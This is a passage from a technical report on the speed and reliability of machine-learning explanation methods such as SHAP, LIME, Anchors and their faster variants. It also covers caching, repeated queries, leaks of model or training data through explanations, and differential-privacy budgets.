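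Jethani and colleagues timed these methods on 1,000 images from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. They also tested whether the explanations had found the important pixels, in which case a classifier's accuracy should fall quickly when those pixels are removed and stay high when only those pixels remain. The table gives the average time per image and includes FastSHAP, the amortised explainer they introduced.

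| Method | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Imagenette | Accuracy score without top pixels, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | Accuracy score with only top pixels, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 ms | 2.4 ms | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 23 ms | 18 ms | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 55 ms | 55 ms | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 60 ms | 63 ms | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 s | 0.36 s | 0.65 | 0.79 |
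| KernelSHAP | 27 s | 65 s | 0.64 | 0.78 |

KernelSHAP took more than a thousand times as long as Grad-CAM, but its explanations scored only slightly better on one measure and much worse on the other. An engineer debugging an image classifier could remove most of the wait by changing the method, which counts against treating slow responses purely as an information systems problem. However, gradient methods such as Grad-CAM need access to the network's internals and do not work on ordinary decision trees.

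The time needed to generate a counterfactual explanation depends on how many candidate changes the software tries. If each try takes 0.1 milliseconds, 1,000 candidates take a tenth of a second. But an applicant who is far from approval may need a much longer search than one who narrowly missed it, so the average time is a poor predictor of how long the slowest searches take, and those matter most when there is a fixed time limit.

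Influence functions take longer to compute as the training set grows. Koh and Liang's method does one large calculation and then compares the result with every training example, so a bank with a million past loans would need a million comparisons for each question. Each comparison is quick, but together they help explain why the insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study found the method too slow to be practical.

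### Exact algorithms for trees

Shapley values can be calculated exactly for decision trees without an exponential number of steps. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that a direct calculation takes on the order of T × L × 2^M steps, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and M the number of features. The paper's algorithm, TreeSHAP, takes on the order of T × L × D² steps, where D is the depth of the trees. It is faster because the path to any leaf tests only a few features, and the others do not affect whether an input reaches that leaf. TreeSHAP follows each path and tracks the share of feature subsets of each size that would reach the leaf.

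The bank's fraud detector has 250 trees, each with a depth of at most six and therefore at most 64 leaves. TreeSHAP needs about 250 × 64 × 36 = 576,000 simple steps to explain a payment, without evaluating each of the more than 10^26 subsets of the 87 features. With 100 background rows and default settings, KernelSHAP would need 222,200 model runs to explain the same payment. At 0.1 milliseconds per run, that would take 22 seconds, more than 100 times the limit.

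Some of TreeSHAP's speed comes from how it handles missing features. Its path-dependent version uses counts of training examples stored in the tree, while its background version averages over a chosen set of background data. The two versions give different attributions when features are correlated, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is efficient, but it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. A bank using this version also cannot compare an applicant with rejected applicants only, a choice that reversed the explanation in the earlier loan example.

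The background version has become faster too. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the amount of data, and *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends the approach to deep trees. Banks now have less reason to accept the path-dependent version for its speed.

Yang's Fast TreeSHAP has two versions. One skips unnecessary calculations and runs about 1.5 times as fast as TreeSHAP while using the same amount of memory. The other runs about 2.5 times as fast because it first stores results for every combination of features on each path. These results depend only on the model, so they can be reused for every later explanation. Computing them in advance saves time once the number of explanations exceeds 2^(D+1)/D, which is about 22 for trees of depth 6, 205 for depth 10 and 2,341 for depth 14. Memory use also grows exponentially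 with depth, and Yang puts the practical limit on an ordinary laptop at about 16 levels.

Wettenstein and colleagues write the Shapley value differently. If every other feature is present with probability p, a feature's Shapley value is its expected effect, averaged over p from 0 to 1. In the example of the job and the guarantor, the job adds ten points whenever the guarantor is present, so its expected effect is 10p, which averages to 5. The algorithm evaluates this effect at only eight values of p, which in their tests reduced the error to the level of ordinary rounding. On a standard processor, it ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP across 12 benchmark models. XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models, has adopted the code, so its users can get the faster algorithm without changing their own programs.

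Very deep trees take longer to explain. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports times for five text-classification datasets, with trees up to 100 levels deep. TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per text, and an alternative, Linear TreeSHAP, took 7 to 87. QuadraSHAP's algorithm was two to four times as fast as Linear TreeSHAP. *WOODELF-HD* notes that Linear TreeSHAP can also suffer from numerical errors. One way to detect them is to check that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its base value.

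Engineers can apply TreeSHAP to a model that isn't tree-based by training a tree ensemble to imitate it, but the resulting explanations describe the imitation rather than the original model. For tree-based models, exact explanations usually take well under a second, so response time does little to explain why banks that rely on such models lack interactive tools.

### Computing ahead of time

An organisation can also compute explanations before anyone asks for them. Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues (2016) point out in *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* that the main weakness of this approach for charts is the enormous number of requests a user might make. Explanations have the same problem. Suppose a loan form has ten fields that an applicant could change, each with five alternative values. There are 50 ways to change one field, but 6^10, or about 60 million, versions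 of the whole form. At 21 seconds per explanation, the 50 single-field changes would take under 18 minutes, while all the versions would take about 40 years.

Precomputation therefore works better for the first question about a case than for follow-ups. SemanticLens, the system that Labarta and colleagues built, runs its heaviest computations in advance for this reason.

Software can also predict the user's next request and start on it early. Nielsen gives the example of Instagram's early app, which uploaded a photograph while the user was still choosing a filter. A bank's system could start computing an attribution when a loan officer opens an applicant's file, and prepare explanations for small changes in the applicant's income while the officer reads. If the prediction is wrong, the system wastes computing time and the officer waits as long as usual.

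### Showing a rough answer first

Zgraggen and colleagues tested another remedy with 24 students, who each explored three datasets. In one session, a rough version of each chart appeared quickly, and the software refined it over six seconds for half the students and 12 for the rest. In another, the finished charts appeared only after the same six or 12 seconds. In the remaining session, they appeared almost instantly.

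Students reported 1.48 insights per minute with instant charts, 1.36 with rough charts and 1.07 when they had to wait. The difference between instant and rough charts was not statistically significant. But students highlighted data 4.6 times per minute with instant charts and 2.1 times with rough ones, so rough charts did not fully substitute for instant ones.

An interface for KernelSHAP could show provisional attributions after 200 subsets and refine them until it reached 2,108. Because the total is fixed in advance, the interface could also display an accurate progress bar, which Nielsen recommends for waits of more than ten seconds. A counterfactual search has no fixed total, so a percentage would be misleading.

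The main risk is that people act on the rough version. When rough charts appeared first, the students let a chart finish loading after 46% of their actions, compared with 56% when nothing appeared until the end. Zgraggen and colleagues did not check whether the reported insights were true. With explanations, an early estimate could have the wrong sign, so a loan officer might tell an applicant that a guarantor counted against them when the guarantor had helped. Error bars would help, although even experts sometimes misread them. A safer design would leave a feature out until it is reasonably certain whether its effect is positive or negative.

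Some people may also trust a slow answer more. One student was more confident in the delayed charts "because there is lots of data behind it", even though the finished charts used all the data in every session.

### Amortised explainers

An amortised explainer is a second model that learns to produce explanations of the first in a single run. FastSHAP's explainer takes an image and returns a value for each patch. In training, the software picks a random image and a random subset S of its patches, and measures the error

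( v(S) − v(∅) − sum of the explainer's values for the patches in S )²

where v(∅) is the output with every patch hidden. If revealing the patches in S raises the output by six points, their values should add up to about six. The software then adjusts the explainer to reduce the error and repeats this with many images and subsets. Shapley values give the smallest average error when the sampling favours the right subsets and all the values together add up to the full change in output. The explainer can therefore learn them without ever seeing a correct example.

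Training takes a long time, so an explainer saves computing time only if people request enough explanations. The break-even point is

number of explanations = training time ÷ time saved per explanation

On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 693.57 minutes to train and then 0.04 minutes to explain 1,000 images, while KernelSHAP took 453.69 minutes to explain 1,000 images. FastSHAP therefore takes less total time after about 1,530 explanations (693.57 ÷ (0.45369 − 0.00004)). On Imagenette, it does so after about 135 (146.49 ÷ (1.0895 − 0.00004)), because the training set was about a fifth the size of CIFAR-10's and KernelSHAP was slower on its images.

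The result depends heavily on which method FastSHAP is compared with. Against Grad-CAM, which was already fast, FastSHAP would need to produce about two million explanations on CIFAR-10 to make up for its training time. An organisation would have to want Shapley values in particular, or care about FastSHAP's better scores, to justify the training.

The calculation also treats all machine time as equal. Training can run overnight, but a doctor has to wait 27 seconds for KernelSHAP. A hospital might sensibly train an explainer for only 500 explanations if doctors would otherwise stop asking for them. However, a model update may require new training and restart the count. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) acknowledges that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model, but predicts large savings for companies that monitor a model constantly or send users an explanation with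 every prediction.

On the census, news and bankruptcy data, FastSHAP was as accurate as KernelSHAP with 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations, slightly fewer than KernelSHAP's default. KernelSHAP can reduce its error by running for longer, but a trained explainer such as FastSHAP gives the same answer however long the user waits. It may also be less reliable for cases that were rare in its training data, and the output does not show when this happens. For a disputed decision, running a slower method would be a sensible check.

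*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim et al., 2024) presents a simpler way to train explainers. The explainer learns to predict quick, inaccurate estimates of the attributions, which works if the estimates are right on average. Suppose the correct attribution for income is −2 and the estimates for similar applicants are −1, −3, −2.5 and −1.5. The best single prediction is their average, −2. Noise of this kind slows the training but does not change what the explainer eventually learns. But if the estimates are too high on average, the explainer learns the wrong values, and more training does not correct them.

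The approach used by Covert and colleagues often produced explanations about ten times as fast as existing methods. They also applied it to LIME and to estimating how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. For those estimates, it was generally worthwhile with more than about 1,000 examples.

A more radical option is to build a model that produces its own attributions. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes a model that outputs Shapley values with each prediction, and warns that fast, accessible explanations could encourage superficial trust. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, obtain Shapley values in a single run from additive models, which sum the separate effects of individual features or small groups of features. Such models cannot represent every complicated interaction between features. They also would not help a bank explain a model it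 already uses, because the bank would have to replace that model.

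## Repeated queries

A loan officer who has seen why a model refused an applicant will probably then ask whether a higher income or a guarantor would have changed the decision, and why the model accepted someone similar. These questions overlap, so the software can reuse some of its earlier work to answer later ones. But the officer may also compare the answers and find that they conflict. An attacker can combine answers to copy the model or learn about the people in the model's data.

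### Reusing model runs

In the earlier example with 30 features and 100 background rows, KernelSHAP took 21 seconds per explanation. If the officer then changes only the applicant's income, about half the results stay the same, because about half the feature subsets leave out income and KernelSHAP fills it in from the background data. Software that has saved the earlier results and uses the same subsets and background data can therefore answer in about half the time with no loss of accuracy.

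Hasani, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues (2021) describe Shahin, a system that also reuses model runs between applicants. In their test on census data, running the model took 88% of LIME's time. Saving every run helps little, because two random sets of altered copies rarely contain the same row. Shahin therefore chooses copies that many applicants can share.

Suppose a bank wants LIME explanations for 50,000 applicants. Shahin samples 1,000 of them and looks for combinations of values that often occur together, such as a permanent job and a rented home. For each combination, it generates 100 synthetic applicants with those values and draws their other values at random. It then runs the model on them and stores the results. To explain the decision for an applicant with a permanent job and a rented home, Shahin retrieves the stored synthetic applicants for that combination and generates only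 as many new ones as LIME still needs. It then finishes the explanation as LIME normally does.

Hasani and colleagues report that Shahin made LIME 10.8 times as fast for a batch of 1,000 people in the census data and 20.8 times as fast for 50,000. However, their average times for the batch of 1,000 were 15.67 seconds without Shahin and 1.84 with it, a smaller speedup of about 8.5 times. For batches of 1,000 or more, Shahin on a single processor core finished sooner than ordinary LIME spread over eight machines. The largest speedup for KernelSHAP was about 18 times.

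These gains come from having all the requests in advance, but an interactive system receives them one at a time. Shahin has a second version for this case, which stores the copies from each request and reuses any that fit the next one. After about 100 requests, it works out which combinations are common. When its memory is full, it discards the least recently used copies. This version took 5.59 seconds per LIME explanation on the census data, which is within Nielsen's ten-second limit but well over one second. The test requests concerned different people in random order. A series of questions about one applicant would overlap much more, so the saving might be larger, but Hasani and colleagues did not test this.

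Shahin ranked the features in the same order as the original methods. Its LIME values differed from the originals by up to 0.1, about as much as LIME's values differ between two runs with different random seeds. Shahin is therefore about as accurate as LIME. However, applicants with a permanent job and a rented home share the same 100 stored copies. If those copies happen to be unrepresentative, all of these applicants get explanations with a similar error, which an analyst could mistake for a pattern in the model.

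### Reusing earlier rules

Software can also reuse parts of finished explanations. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, explains a prediction with a rule that is nearly always enough to produce it, such as "a permanent job and no missed payments means approval". It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. After each addition, it runs the model on altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule and measures the rule's precision, which is how often the prediction stays the same. By default, it stops when it is reasonably confident that the precision is at least 95%.

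*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, ICML 2026) speeds this up by storing unfinished rules. For each input it explains from scratch, it saves the rule as it stood when its precision reached 80%. This rule has fewer conditions than the finished one, so it fits more inputs.

When a new input arrives, MAnchors searches its memory for the most similar earlier input. If nothing is similar enough, it runs Anchors as usual and saves the new unfinished rule. Otherwise it adapts the stored rule by replacing each condition with the closest match in the new input, then adding conditions until the precision reaches 95%. For example, if the stored rule for a positive film review has the word "best" as a condition, and the new review contains "nice" instead, the condition becomes "nice".

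| Task and model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gradient-boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× |
| Income, random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× |
| Film reviews, random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× |
| Photographs, YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× |
| Film reviews, Llama 2 (7B) | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× |

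The gain was largest for Llama 2, a slow language model, because MAnchors needed 87% fewer altered copies. An explanation still took nearly a minute, which is too long for a conversation. The explanations also became slightly worse. The average rule grew from 4.34 conditions to 5.39 and covered 9% of similar inputs instead of 10%. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring a closer match before reusing a rule, although the memory would then take longer to fill enough to help.

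An explanation from MAnchors depends on which questions people asked earlier. Two hospitals with the same model, input, settings and random seed could get different rules because their memories hold different cases. The list of six things that an explanation depends on is therefore incomplete unless the settings include the memory's contents. Shahin has the same problem because its stored copies depend on the other people in the batch. An organisation that wants to reproduce these explanations later must also save the memory, or rerun disputed cases without the shortcut.

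### What a cache key must contain

The simplest form of reuse is a cache, which stores each finished answer under a key and returns it when someone repeats the question. Two questions with the same key get the same answer, so the key must include everything that could change the explanation.

| Item | What the key should record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fingerprint of the model file and of the code that prepares its inputs | The user gets an explanation of last month's model |
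| Input | Every value the model receives | Two similar applicants get one explanation |
| Background data | A fingerprint of the reference rows | Income gets −2, the value against all applicants, when the user asked for a comparison with rejected applicants, which gives +1 |
| Method | Its name and library version | A library upgrade changes how many features the method reports, but old answers remain |
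| Settings | The number of samples, the output to explain and the grouping of features | A rough estimate appears in place of a full one |
| Random seed | The seed, or the rule for choosing it | Two runs that would have differed count as the same |

A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. Identifying a model by its fingerprint is safer than using a name such as "credit model", which a team may keep through several rounds of retraining. The cache could then return stale answers after an update, which is the best-known hazard of caching.

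It isn't safe to reuse a cached explanation from one model for another just because both make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that agreed on a prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features. For example, a person's sex might be in the top three for only one model, so a fairness audit would reach a different conclusion depending on which explanation the cache returned.

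Engineers may also want to round inputs so that more applicants, such as those aged 41 and 43, can share a cached explanation. Patel (2026), *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, suggests that this is risky. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from census data, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten age bands. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested, but the typical change in KernelSHAP's value for age was 2.4 to 59 times as large as its ordinary variation between runs. The overall ranking of features barely changed, so a cache with rounded ages might be adequate for listing the main reasons, but it would be a poor source for the value assigned to age.

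Methods that use random sampling also need a rule for choosing the seed. Patel computed each seed from the person's record and the number of the repeat, so the work could be divided among several processors without changing the results. The same rule gave each person the same altered copies before and after the change in age. This would also help with what-if questions, because the officer would see less random variation between the two answers.

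### Explanation as a query language

A cache only helps with questions that someone has already asked. Databases handle new questions through query languages such as SQL, in which users describe the result they want and the software works out how to find it. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language of this kind, called ExplAIner, for questions about a model. Its users would define what counts as an explanation instead of choosing from a fixed set of methods.

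Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who has a permanent job and also has either a guarantor or both savings and a clean record. An applicant with all four gets a loan. A user might ask which combinations of these facts would have been enough. The job and the guarantor would have sufficed, and so would the job, the savings and the clean record. The user might then ask for the smallest sufficient set, which is the job and the guarantor, or for the facts that appear in every sufficient set, of which the job is the only one.

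ExplAIner expresses these questions with partly completed forms. Its queries can test whether one form contains all the entries of another, whether it has at least as many entries, and whether the model accepts every completion of a form or rejects every one. The form with only the job and the guarantor filled in is a sufficient explanation because the model accepts every completion of it. It is the smallest one because no form with fewer entries has that property. An earlier language, FOIL, could not compare the number of entries, and Arenas and colleagues proved that it could not express "smallest" in this sense, even for decision trees.

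They also measure how much work the answers take by counting calls to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. For any fixed question in ExplAIner, checking a proposed explanation takes a fixed number of calls, however large the model. Finding an explanation is harder, and for some questions no polynomial number of calls is enough, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong. With Opt-FOIL, a more restricted language for requesting the smallest or otherwise best explanation, the number of calls grows only polynomially.

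The procedure for Opt-FOIL finds any valid explanation, then repeatedly checks for a better one until there is none. With 20 yes-or-no features, finding one explanation takes up to about 40 solver calls. Searching for the smallest explanation can improve on the first at most 20 times, so the whole process needs fewer than 900 calls. But a single call can take exponentially long in the worst case, though solvers are often fast in practice.

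This approach suits follow-up questions well. Arenas and colleagues show how to rank explanations while ignoring one feature, such as gender, so a user could repeat a question ignoring that feature without needing a new algorithm. Improving the solver or how it handles common operations could also speed up many kinds of question.

However, these theorems apply only to models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs for which it is easy to check whether every way of completing a form gets the same result. Decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit qualify, but large random forests and neural networks, the models for which people most need explanations, generally do not.

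### Different answers to the same question

Running LIME twice on the same prediction can produce two different explanations, because each run draws new randomly altered copies of the input. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability is the most frequent criticism of the method.

Suppose that with unlimited copies, a patient's fourth and fifth most important features would have weights of 0.030 and 0.028, and that in a normal run each estimate has a standard error of 0.004. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the two features swap places in about 36% of runs. Using four times as many copies would halve the standard errors, but the features would still swap in 24% of runs. Reducing this to 5% would take about 22 times the original number of copies. The gaps between more important features are larger, which helps explain why repeated LIME runs agreed on only three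 of the five features in the breast-cancer test described earlier.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) dealt with LIME's randomness by running it 20 times for each example. Averaging 20 runs reduces the random error to less than a quarter of a single run's, but takes 20 times as long. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems and proposed remedies, describes a similar trade-off between stability and efficiency.

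Patel measured the variation for the census model and found LIME between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP. However, KernelSHAP made 60,000 model runs per explanation (1,500 subsets with 40 background rows), while LIME made only 5,000. With only 12 features, KernelSHAP could also sample more than a third of the possible subsets. The result is a reason for caution about LIME at common settings, but it does not prove that LIME would be less consistent with equal computing time.

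Other tests have found less variation. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME explained each of 100 photographs ten times. Its rankings of the ten most important patches mostly agreed, with an average score of 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The test divided each photograph into the same patches every time, which removed one source of randomness. Some methods hardly vary at all. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found no variation when it ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input.

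A cache would hide LIME's variation from users without making its answers more correct. If the first run happened to put the fifth feature in fourth place, everyone who later asked the same question would see that order, and might find it more convincing because others saw it too. A better design would store the average and spread of several runs, and tell the user when two features are too close to rank.

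Anyone comparing two explanations also needs to know how much their values vary between repeated runs. When Patel replaced exact ages with age bands, LIME's value for age changed by more than its usual variation in only two of six tests. In the other four, an engineer who ran LIME once before and once after the change could easily have mistaken random variation for an effect of the age bands.

### Disagreement between methods

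People also repeat a question by using a second explanation method to answer it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to understand the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

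The interviewees compared the explanations' conclusions rather than their exact numbers, since 24 of them considered values from different methods not directly comparable. Twenty-one saw a disagreement if two methods gave different top features, 19 if a feature counted in favour in one explanation and against in the other, and 18 if the top features came in a different order. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

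Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If one lists income, missed payments and age, and the other lists income, missed payments and job, their agreement is 2/3. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that they found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings, between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable.

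They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Sometimes both methods are right. In the invented scoring rule from earlier, an applicant with £30,000 gets a SHAP value of −2 for income. A method that reports how the score changes with income, as LIME roughly does with some settings, gives +2 for each extra £10,000. The SHAP value is negative because the applicant earns less than average, and the other value is positive because earning more would raise the score. An interface that labelled both numbers "effect of income" would make them seem to contradict each other.

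*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that two methods can meaningfully disagree only if they explain the same output and treat missing features in the same way, and that many reported disagreements do not meet these conditions. A well-designed system could prevent much of the confusion by recording the output and the treatment of missing features, and by stating what each number measures. It could not remove the problem altogether because, as the paper also notes, no attribution method can have every property that people find intuitive.

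*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement between two explanation methods does not by itself show that either is faithful to the model. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both test the model on artificial inputs that may be unlike any real applicant, so any odd behaviour on those inputs could distort both explanations.

### Answers that contradict earlier ones

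An explanation of one case can also seem to contradict the explanation of another. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) gives an example with two unnamed features, restated here as a loan decision. The model accepts an applicant with five years in a job and no other loans, and the explanation is the rule "more than 0 years in the job means acceptance". The user then tries 20 years and five other loans. The first rule still applies, but the model refuses the applicant, and the explanation is "more than 10 years in the job and more than three loans means refusal".

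The two rules conflict under strict logic, but people often treat a general rule as true until a more specific one overrides it. Someone who learns that birds fly and then that penguins don't will usually conclude that penguins are an exception. This reasoning is called non-monotonic because new information can lead someone to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Here the second rule is more specific, since the first also covers everyone the second does, so the second takes priority and the conflict disappears.

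Even under this reading, a user can get confused. Suppose the model accepts the second applicant too, as the user expected, but the new explanation is that people with more than ten years in the job are accepted if they have another loan and refused if they have none. The user has seen only acceptances, yet now has to expect a refusal for someone with 20 years in the job and no loans. Paulino-Passos and Toni suspect that such changes are especially troublesome because they follow an answer that confirmed the user's expectations. They did not test this on people, and their account assumes an explanation method without randomness, so it does not cover LIME unless the seed is fixed.

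The Glass-Box prototype shows how such contradictions arise in use. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020; not the paper by Arya and colleagues with the same main title) describes the system, which answers spoken or typed questions about a decision tree for credit. A user can ask "Why?" and get the shortest counterfactual explanation, such as being older than 25. The user can then rule out age, insist on a particular feature, or ask what would happen if some details were different. Repeating "Why?" produces further explanations, usually longer ones, until none remain.

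Sokol and Flach noticed that users tended to apply an explanation of one case to others that seemed similar. A user who is told that being older than 25 would have changed the decision may conclude that the model accepts everyone over 25, and then see it refuse a 40-year-old. Both answers are correct, but the user has reason to distrust them. One remedy is to state where each explanation applies, for instance by giving the range over which one feature could vary while the others stay the same.

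Glass-Box takes its explanations directly from the tree that makes the decisions, so a real contradiction points to a fault in the model. With LIME, the fault could lie in the model or in the explanation, and the user cannot tell which. Repeated questions help auditors for a similar reason. Paulino-Passos and Toni cite earlier work showing that a company could hide its use of a protected feature in any single explanation, but an auditor who asks about many cases may catch the inconsistency.

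### What explanations reveal about a model

The same persistence helps people who want to copy a model. Some explanation methods report the gradient, a list of the output's sensitivity to each feature. For a model that is a weighted sum,

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

the gradient is (w₁, w₂, …, w_d), whatever the input. One explanation therefore reveals every weight, and one score is then enough to work out b. In the invented scoring rule, the gradient is 2 for income and −3 for missed payments, which is the whole rule. Without explanations, someone would need d + 1 well-chosen scores to get as far.

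SHAP values take slightly longer to decode. At an income of £30,000 the value is −2, and at £40,000 it is 0, so each extra £10,000 must add two points. The first value then also reveals the average income in the background data, which is 3 − (−2)/2 = 4 in units of £10,000, or £40,000. An average over thousands of people may be harmless, but some engineers use a single reference row to save time. If that row describes a real applicant, the same calculation reveals that person's income.

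More complicated models are harder to copy, but explanations still help an attacker copy them. Many neural networks behave like a weighted sum within small regions of the input, and each gradient reveals the weights for one region. Researchers have shown that attackers can reconstruct simple networks from gradients with far fewer queries than from predictions alone. Others have copied models using counterfactual explanations, which help an attacker by showing where the model's decision changes.

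If Glass-Box tells someone that being older than 25 would have changed the decision, its decision tree must contain a split at age 25. Finding that threshold among 64 possible ages from predictions alone would take about six queries. A tree with 64 leaves has 63 splits, so an attacker who learned a new split from each answer would know them all after 63 answers, though perhaps not how they are arranged in the tree.

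Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions from people the organisation does not trust, adding noise to the thresholds, or replacing the thresholds with phrases such as "slightly older". Vague phrases protect less than they seem to, because an attacker can still find the threshold by asking what would happen at particular ages. They are also less helpful to an honest applicant, who may need to know the exact figure. A limit on questions also makes the tool less helpful, because interactive explanations are meant to let people keep asking.

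### What explanations reveal about people

Explanations can also reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, a problem known as membership inference. If a model was trained on cancer patients, knowing that someone's record was included may be enough to disclose a diagnosis. Models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, and both predictions and explanations can reflect this difference. Researchers have found that gradient explanations can help an attacker guess membership better than chance, and that people with unusual records tend to be more exposed. Methods such as LIME, which rely on altered copies of the input, seem to leak less. Explanations that show users actual training examples leak the most, because they disclose the records directly. The insurer that wanted to show customers the most influential past drivers would have had this problem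 even with a faster method.

Caches can also leak information. If an unusual question is answered instantly, the user can infer that someone else has asked it before. Sharing stored results only within a team, or only for common questions, reduces this risk, but the cache can then answer fewer queries.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what answers can reveal about any one person. It requires enough randomness that replacing one person's record with another's changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that Ann's record is in the data can be at most 52.5% sure after one answer.

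The losses add up over repeated questions. A hundred answers with a loss of 0.1 each can add up to a total of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and could leave the attacker more than 99.99% sure. A more careful calculation, which allows for a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, lowers this upper limit to about 5.9, but that is still very weak protection. An organisation therefore sets a privacy budget, which is the largest total loss it will accept, and stops answering new questions when the budget is used up.

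The cost of a small budget is noise. Take the SHAP value of −2 for income, with 1,000 applicants as background data and incomes capped at £100,000. Replacing one applicant can change the average income by at most £100, which changes the value by 0.02 points. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of

largest possible change ÷ ε = 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 points

which leaves the answer usable. But if a total budget of 1 has to last for 100 answers, each gets only 0.01, and the average noise rises to 2 points. About 18% of the time, the applicant would then see a positive number instead of −2. With 100 background rows instead of 1,000, the noise would be ten times as large again. An explanation that reports several features has to divide its share of the budget among them.

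A cache lets the tool return the same noisy answer when a query is repeated, which reveals nothing new and so uses none of the budget. If the tool added fresh noise each time, a user could ask the same question 100 times and average most of the noise away.

This calculation protects only the people in the background data. The model's weights also come from people's records, which organisations usually protect by adding noise during training. If the training satisfies differential privacy, the organisation can answer any number of questions from the model alone without further privacy loss for the people in the training data. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and the model may be least accurate for small groups. Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from copying the model, since it protects individual records and not the weights.

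A budget also has to cover everyone who might share answers. If a bank gives each of 50 users a separate budget of 1 and they pool what they learn, the total loss can reach 50. The bank therefore needs a record of every answer it has given, across all interfaces and users, to decide whether the next one would exceed the budget.

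## Changing models and data

A stored explanation stays the same when the model or the data change. Suppose a bank keeps the attributions for every loan decision, and an applicant asks about a decision six months after it was made. Whether the stored explanation is still right depends on what has changed since the decision and what the applicant wants to know.

| Event | What a stored explanation still describes correctly | Where it is out of date | What to recompute |
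|---|---|---|---|
| The bank retrains the model | The decision that the old model made | How the current model would treat the same application | Explanations for open cases, and advice on how to get approved |
| The applicants change (drift), but the model does not | Each past decision, relative to the background data of the time | The comparison with today's applicants | Summaries of the model's behaviour across all applicants |
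| The bank replaces the background data or the explanation method | The answer to the question that the old method asked | Any comparison between old and new numbers | Every explanation that people will set beside a new one |

The bank may refuse an applicant in March and change its model before the applicant asks why in June. If the software has updated its stored explanations using the new model, it could give the applicant reasons that played no part in the refusal. An applicant who plans to reapply, however, needs the new model's explanation, and the old one could mislead them. The bank therefore has to keep the old explanation and compute a new one, and the interface has to show which model each describes.

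### New background data

Take a model f = 2a + b and an input with a = 5 and b = 4, which gives an output of 14. If the background data average 3 for a and 1 for b, the attributions are

a: 2 × (5 − 3) = 4

b: 1 × (4 − 1) = 3

Now suppose that the average of a rises to 4.5. The attributions become

a: 2 × (5 − 4.5) = 1

b: 1 × (4 − 1) = 3

The top feature is now b, although the model, the input and the output of 14 are unchanged. The base value, which is the output for an average input, has risen from 7 to 10. The value of a, which is 5, used to be well above average and is now only slightly above it, so it contributes less to the output.

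This switch happens when someone replaces the background data with more recent cases, not from drift alone. If the bank keeps the old background, the attributions stay at 4 and 3 and remain correct, but "compared with the average applicant" refers to people who applied years ago. Putting a date on the comparison would avoid most of the confusion.

A new explanation method can have the same effect. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) sorts versions of the Shapley value by how they represent a missing feature. One common version replaces it with values from the whole background dataset, and another uses only values that fit the known features. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on artificial data in which people with salaries above 75,000 earn no commission. The first version gave commission considerable importance, while the second gave it almost none because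 salary already contained the relevant information. A software upgrade that switched from the first version to the second could remove commission from a list of reasons without any change to the model.

### Comparing two versions of a model

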